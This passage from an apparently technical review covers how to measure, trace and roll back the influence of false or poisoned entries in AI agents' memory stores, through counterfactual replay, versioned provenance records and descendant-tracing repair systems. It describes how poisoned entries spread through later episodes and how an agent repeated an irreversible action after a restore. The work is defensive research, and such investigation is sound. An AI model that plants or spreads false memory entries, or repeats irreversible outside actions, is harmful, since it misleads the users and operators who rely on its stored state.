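|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect on day 22 | 0 |
| Shapley value on day 22 | −0.5 |
| Effect of writing A on day 1 | −0.9 |

The Shapley value corrects the misleading zero, but it still treats A and B as independent contributors. It gives the original and the copy equal shares, even though preventing the original would have removed most of the harm.

The difference is even clearer if a clean-up deletes A on day 15. A then has no effect at reading on day 22, because it is no longer there to remove. But writing A still lowers the average score by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2, because it makes B much more likely.

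An analyst can't calculate the effect of writing A using only the store from day 22. Deleting both notes would raise the score to 1, but treating that change as A's effect assumes that B could only have come from A and ignores what the second agent might have written instead. Without A, the agent might have run the tests, found that they passed and saved a note telling later agents to run them before every release. The store doesn't contain that note, so the analyst has to re-run the second episode without A to learn what the agent would have written.

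### Re-running the episodes in between

To measure the effect of writing A by counterfactual replay, an analyst restores the store from a snapshot taken just before the write, blocks the write, and gives the later agents their original requests in the original order. Each agent reads from the altered store and may write to it, so the changes accumulate until the release episode. The analyst then does the same with the write left in, and repeats both versions many times.

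The result depends on what replaces A. Blocking the write measures the effect of having a note at all, while replacing A with "test server down on Monday, try again tomorrow" isolates the effect of leaving out the reason for the failure.

Replaying whole histories takes a lot of compute. If 30 episodes followed the write, 400 repeats of each version would take 24,000 episodes, while measuring A's effect at reading would take only 800. Calculating Shapley values for ten writes would require running a separate history for each of 1,024 combinations.

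*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a rule that could save much of this work. The paper studies how to credit individual actions in reinforcement learning, and doesn't test agents with memory. When its method replays a sequence with one action changed, it reuses the recorded result of any later step whose inputs match the original, and samples a new result where they differ. Applied to memory, an episode that would receive the same request and read the same entries doesn't need to run again. If the change reaches only three of the 30 episodes, the replay takes about a tenth of the computation.

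The rule also keeps the replay close to what happened, since unaffected steps keep their original random outcomes. But it assumes that the random draws in a changed situation are unrelated to the original ones, which Li and colleagues adopt as a modelling choice. Another choice could give a different answer about one particular history, as with the sampling mechanisms discussed earlier.

Outside services are a harder problem for replay than cost. Guo and colleagues could restore ALFWorld exactly, and discarded any comparison in which the restored state didn't match the record. A deployed agent may have read a web page that has since changed or used a model that its developer has withdrawn. It may also have sent an email, which a replay shouldn't send again.

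The analyst can play back recorded responses as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. Once the agent makes a new request, the analyst must use a simulated service or stop. New requests are most likely in the histories that the missing note changed most, so discarding those histories makes the effect of the write look too small. If a simulator answers the new requests instead, the estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is.

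Users can't be replayed either. If the second agent had reported on day 8 that the tests passed, the user might have asked for the release a week earlier. A replay that keeps the user's requests fixed misses this effect, so it measures only the influence that passed through the store.

### How close existing experiments come

Training methods come close to measuring the effect of a write, because they have to reward a model for saving useful information. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, train a model that reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short memory after each one. A second model, which stays fixed, uses the memory to extract information. If F(t, j) is the second model's score on piece j with the memory from step t, the gain from rewrite t is

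MG(t) = Σ [ F(t, j) − F(t − 1, j) ], summed over the current piece and all later ones.

This comparison separates what a rewrite added from what the memory already held. But it gives every later piece the old memory unchanged, without letting the writing model continue from it. In the example, it would compare the day-22 agent's behaviour with and without A and omit the second episode, so the estimated effect would be −1 instead of −0.9. Tang and colleagues prove that their method still gives the right training signal on average, but an investigation requires the right answer for one history, which this comparison doesn't provide.

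Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *HiMPO*. Their training method measures how much a memory update changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, with the rest of the context unchanged. To check these estimates, they also restored the earlier version of a memory partway through a task and let the agent continue with live searches. The agent's later updates could then differ too, so the comparison included their effects. However, both comparisons stayed within a single task, so neither tested influence that passes through several separate episodes.

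*When Errors Become Memories* also changes what a model stores and lets the conversation continue, but it tracks an error planted by the researchers within a single conversation. The hospital and Slack tests in *No Attacker Needed* went directly from one user's session to another's, with no episodes in between that could copy the note. Xiong and colleagues' comparison of rules for saving records includes all knock-on effects, but it measures the effects of a whole rule, not of a single record. Abrahamsson and colleagues likewise blocked all exchanges between agents at once in their private-store experiment.

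*ReplayLens* (2026), which audits how agents use records of past outcomes, cites other replay methods that measure the contribution of a step or a stored entry. Some replace a step in an agent's run, and others test an entry both alone and alongside other entries. No published experiment appears to have removed one naturally occurring write, re-run the separate episodes that followed, and measured the change in a later action.

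A simulated environment would be practical for trying this, because the experimenter can restore its state exactly and no outside service has to answer new requests. A chain of three episodes like the one above would be enough to compare the effect of a note when it is read with the effect of writing it.

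## Versioning stored state, tracing its descendants and rolling it back

To re-run the episodes that followed a write, an analyst needs the store as it was just before that write. Many memory systems can't provide this because each new value overwrites the old one. A store that keeps old versions allows these replays and also lets a team find and remove what a false entry led to, even if nobody has time for a causal experiment.

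### What to record at each read and write

An entry's name doesn't identify the text an agent read. A file called MEMORY.md keeps its name through hundreds of edits, and the key "eighth_term" in the scratch-store experiment held first 52 and then 77. A versioned store saves each new text under its own identifier, such as "MEMORY.md, version 12", never changes that text, and records its author and the time. For each episode, the harness lists the versions the agent read and wrote in order, because a note the agent wrote before reading an entry can't have come from that entry.

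The author may be a person, an agent or a consolidation routine, and for the last two the record should name the model. *MemShift* (2026), which studies memories that language models derive from raw records, attaches three facts to each derived memory: how many events its sources contained, which version of a definition it follows, and what wrote it. If any of these changes, the memory may be out of date. Of the three formats *MemShift* compares for moving memories between products, only one can store the version of a source document, and that field is optional. Without the version, an auditor may learn that a memory came from a certain web page but not what the page contained at the time.

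The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published an older standard for such records, called PROV, in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as one version of a file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as an episode, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. PROV can express that an activity used an entity, that it generated an entity, and that one entity derives from another. Recording that an activity used one entity and generated another doesn't imply that the second derives from the first.

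Even a correct derivation record does not show that the stored content is true. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. It cites PROV for its source checks and adds that these checks do not certify the source's statement.

### Following a false entry through six episodes

Suppose a harness has logged these six episodes:

| Episode | Read | Wrote or did |
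|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | wrote A |
| 2 | A | wrote B |
| 3 | – | wrote C |
| 4 | B, C | wrote D |
| 5 | C | wrote F |
| 6 | D | sent an email |

A customer complains that the email sent in episode 6 was wrong. The trace of that episode shows only that the agent had read D. The store's records show that episode 4 wrote D after reading B and C, and that episode 2 wrote B after reading A. An investigator therefore has four entries to check, three of which don't appear in episode 6's trace.

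If A turns out to be false, the investigator can trace forwards. They start a list containing only A and go through all the reads and writes in chronological order. Whenever an episode reads something on the list, they add everything it writes or does afterwards. This puts B, D and the email on the list, but not C or F.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe the same procedure as a search through a graph, with an arrow from each item to the items an agent produced from it:

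affected(R) = R and everything reachable from R along these arrows,

where R is the set of items known to be bad. They then tested what six existing memory systems, including Mem0, do after someone deletes or corrects a source or a tool changes. Between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items stayed in service, and over 92 per cent of later actions used invalid information. None of the six systems was designed to trace descendants, so the figures show the cost of leaving this out.

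*MemoryDojo* offers a way to measure how often deleting the original poisoned entries would be enough, by counting the later sessions that retrieve those entries but no newer ones with the same content.

### Why the list of suspects may be wrong

Episode 4 read both B and C, but it may have taken everything in D from C. In that case, D and the email don't depend on A. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for teams of agents, when an agent writes a memory based on a message, the new record inherits the identifiers of every memory the agent retrieved and every source it could see, whether or not the agent used them. The list of suspect records then grows for the same reason that cautious source labels spread. Replaying episode 4 without B would show whether B affected D.

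The list of possibly affected entries is longest when the false entry is in a file the agent always loads, because it could have affected everything written after it, and tracing can't separate the good entries from the bad.

Unlogged reads make the list too short, which is more dangerous because a false entry missing from the list stays in use and appears sound. If episode 5 had opened B with a shell command that the harness didn't log, F would also be a suspect, but the trace would leave it off the list. A log of search results can have the same gap. *MemoryDojo* describes a case in Memora, a memory system, where a search finds an ordinary fact and a link from that fact brings a poisoned episode into the context. The log therefore has to include everything that reached the context window, and anything a tool read from the store without showing it to the model.

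### Restoring a snapshot or removing selected entries

The simplest repair is to restore the snapshot taken just before episode 1. This removes A, B and D, but also C and F, which had nothing to do with A. Restoring a later snapshot wouldn't help, because all later snapshots contain A. Selective removal takes out A, B and D and leaves C and F in place.

Selective removal can still lose good work. D drew on C as well as B, so part of it may have been right. MemoRepair, Zhao and colleagues' system, tries to recover such work in three steps. It first withdraws every affected item so that no agent can use one during the repair. It then builds replacements from the remaining material, for example by rewriting D from C and a corrected B. Finally, it returns a replacement to service only if the replacement and every repaired item it relies on have each passed a test.

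Some repairs cost more than they are worth. If repair i has value wᵢ and cost cᵢ, and λ sets how heavily cost counts, MemoRepair chooses the set of repairs with the largest total of

wᵢ − λcᵢ,

on condition that it never chooses a repair without the others it needs. Suppose that fixing B has a net value of −1 and fixing D has a net value of 3, but D can't be fixed without B. Fixing both gives 2, so the system does both. If D were worth only 0.5, it would do neither. A standard algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

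With complete records, MemoRepair left no affected item in service. This follows from its design, since it withdraws everything reachable in the graph, and it would not hold if reads were missing from the graph. The repair results are more informative. MemoRepair returned to service only 5 to 45 per cent of the items for which it had a possible repair, depending on the test. Attempting every repair would have raised this only slightly, to between 5.5 and 49 per cent. The paper's task score is calculated from missing and outdated items, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would work with the repaired store.

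*Stashbird* (2026), a memory for conversational agents, stores a list of supporting episodes with each relation between people or things. When someone deletes an episode, the system removes it from those lists and deletes a relation only if no supporting episode remains. It also hides any affected summary until a model has rewritten it. This works well if the remaining episodes are independent. If one of them only repeated a false claim from memory, it would still count as support, and the claim could survive after the original episode was deleted.

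*PACMI* (2026) adds options between keeping and removing a stored item. Its example is a travel agent that has stored a hotel as available, based a recommendation on that record and made a decision. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, the system can mark the dependent items as superseded, of historical interest only, or needing verification. The last label suits D, which an investigator has reason to doubt but hasn't shown to be false.

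Restoring everything can bring back outdated items even when nobody has planted or written anything false. In one test of TRACE, an agent left a team and came back after its colleagues had changed the shared plans. Restoring the agent's old memory brought back outdated items, and giving it an empty memory lost all the valid ones. Checking each item separately kept 93 to 98 per cent of the valid information and rejected at least 98 per cent of the rest. In a harder test, no record stated that an item had become outdated, such as a train recommendation that was useless after a change of destination. With two of the three models, the corresponding scores were only 50 to 58 per cent. Descendant tracing would miss such items too, because the train recommendation doesn't derive from anything false.

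Neither method recalls the email. Restoring a snapshot can even cause the agent to send it again, because the restored state has no record of the first send. *ACRFence* (2026) tested for this kind of repetition with Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties outside effects such as payments and messages to an agent's saved states. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the log of outside actions where a restore won't change it, and having the harness check the log before the agent acts.

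### Four systems that keep versions

Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of agent memory, but several recent systems provide some form of it.

| System | What a version contains | When the system saves one | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git Context Controller | A summary of progress, with the code changes | When the agent judges that it has reached a milestone | Look up or restore an earlier commit |
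| ChronoMem | The whole memory | At every write | Describe the earlier state in words, or give its number |
| GitHarness | The user's requirements and the work so far | After each successful turn | A model picks an earlier version to continue from |
| Provenant Memory | One value of one fact | When the value changes | Retract the current value |

Git Context Controller and GitHarness were built to improve performance on long tasks, ChronoMem to let users undo changes, and Provenant Memory to keep answers up to date. None of the four was built mainly for investigation, and none reports a test on poisoned state among its main experiments.

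*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) borrows the commands of Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. An agent can commit its progress, open a branch to try another approach, merge a branch back, or ask for earlier context. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the system solved 80.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 67.2 per cent for the same model without structured memory. Commits and a project roadmap alone raised the score to 69.1 per cent. Adding detailed logs and the command for reading them produced the largest single gain, to 75.3 per cent.

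Those logs would also be the most useful part for an investigator, because they contain the agent's observations, reasoning and actions step by step. The commits are less reliable evidence because a model writes each summary partly from the previous one, so a mistake can pass from commit to commit. If the agent changes a note twice between milestones, the commits also keep only one version.

*GITHARNESS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses users who change their minds. If a user withdraws a requirement from three turns ago, a model looks through the saved versions, picks the latest work that still fits and starts a branch there. GitHarness beat the harness's ordinary behaviour in all 30 combinations of two models, three harnesses and five kinds of task. In one setting, forcing it to continue from the newest version cut its success on coding tasks from 74 to 44 per cent. Git Context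 Controller, tested in the same study for comparison, did worse than the ordinary harness in some combinations, so its benefits depend on the setup.

GitHarness saves a version only after a turn that ends normally. This keeps broken work out of the history, but it also leaves out the failed turns, which are often the ones an investigator most wants to see. In the example of the coding agent that skipped its tests, the problem began with a failed test run.

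*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole memory at every write and lets a user ask for an earlier state in ordinary language, such as the state before a conversation about a trip. To find that state, it searches short descriptions of what each write changed. Its first choice was right in only 20.5 per cent of cases on one set of conversations and 33.4 per cent on another (the paper's text gives 39.4 per cent, which doesn't match its table). The test requests contained no dates or version numbers, so a user who remembers the date might do better.

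ChronoMem discards later versions when it rolls back, so a wrong choice may be hard to reverse. The underlying log of writes is supposed to be append-only and may survive, but an investigator should copy the database before anyone asks for an undo, and then use the version number. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that avoids this problem by keeping every revision unchanged and moving a tag to show which one is active.

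ChronoMem's results also show why a rollback has to change the store. When Su and colleagues left the memory as it was and told a Llama model to answer as if later events hadn't happened, it scored 2.3 out of 100 on questions about the earlier state. After a real rollback it scored 36.1, even though the system often chose the wrong version.

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system, Provenant Memory, that comes closest to keeping the record an investigator needs. It shows the agent one current value for each fact and keeps every earlier value with its source and the reason for the change. If a client's budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the client later calls the second figure a mistake, the system follows a link back to $30,000. In a controlled test, this recovered the earlier value in every case where the system had recorded the wrong update, but in none when the old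 values had been deleted. The planted errors represented honest mistakes, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker wrote false values or false retractions.

Provenant Memory rolls back one fact at a time. In the six-episode example, retracting A would restore whatever A had replaced but leave B and D as current values. The design includes links that could record when an agent used an entry, but Qin and Lu switched them off in their experiments, so there would have been no recorded reads for tracing descendants. To link old and new values, the system must also recognise that two phrases refer to the same fact. On ordinary conversations, one version spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 separate keys, so most updates had no earlier value attached.

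Munirathinam (2026) proposes *memorywire*, a common format for memory operations, and reports that the format's provenance field was the strongest means of recovering a poisoned store in a companion benchmark. This result fits the argument for keeping sources, but it comes from the format's own designer.

### Storage, deletion and simultaneous writers

Saving the whole store at every write eventually takes up a lot of space. If an agent writes 10,000 one-kilobyte entries, the entries take up 10 megabytes, but 10,000 complete snapshots take up about 50 gigabytes. A system can avoid most of this by storing unchanged text only once, or by keeping occasional snapshots and a log of the writes between them.

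Deleting personal data is a harder problem, because an investigator wants a history that nobody can erase, while a user may have a legal right to erase part of it. By default, the delete command in Munirathinam's format hides an entry but keeps it for auditors. A stronger setting removes the entry to comply with requests under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Deleted text may also survive in summaries and old snapshots. According to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, it is still an open question how reliably memory systems pass a deletion on to derived facts. After restoring an old snapshot, an operator has to repeat every deletion that users have requested since it was taken.

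One compromise is to erase the text but keep its identifier and links. An investigator can then still find the descendants of a deleted entry, but can't read the entry or replay an episode that used it. The identifier should be random. If a program calculates it from the text, anyone who has the identifier can test guesses against it and easily recover a short entry such as a phone number.

When an entry links to an editable document, the harness has to save a copy of what the agent read each time it opened the link, as well as a version number.

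When several agents write to one store at the same time, one can overwrite another's changes without either seeing a conflict. For example, two agents might both read version 4 of a file and save edited copies, and the second save would replace the first. To prevent this, each write can include the number of the version it was based on, so that the store can reject the second write or keep both as branches. ChronoMem processes each user's writes one at a time, but Su and colleagues did not test it with many simultaneous sessions.

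Episodes still running during a clean-up can also undo it. An agent that read A before its removal still has A in its context window and may later save the false claim as a new entry. That entry would have a later date and, if the harness didn't log the original read, no visible connection to A. The operator can prevent this by stopping such episodes or blocking their writes.

### Models trained on the affected episodes

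If a developer trained a model on episode 4, some of A's influence may now be in the weights, as may have happened with the message boards at OpenAI. Restoring the store doesn't change the weights. To trace this influence, the developer has to add each saved version of the model to the graph, with a list of the episodes it was trained on. Everything that model later wrote is then listed as possibly affected. That list is rarely useful in itself, but it does show which models need testing.

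MemoRepair, by Zhao and colleagues, treats a trained skill, such as a small set of weights added to a model, as a descendant of the records that trained it. The system uses the graph to separate records whose influence on the skill should be removed from those whose influence should be kept, then removes the unwanted influence with an existing method. It returns the skill to service only if tests show that the unwanted behaviour has gone and the useful behaviour remains.

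Passing such tests doesn't prove that the weights are what they would have been without the bad records, because the tests cover only some inputs. Retraining from a version saved before episode 4, without the affected episodes, would give a firmer guarantee. But it takes much more compute, and it is possible only if the developer kept both the earlier version and the list of training episodes.
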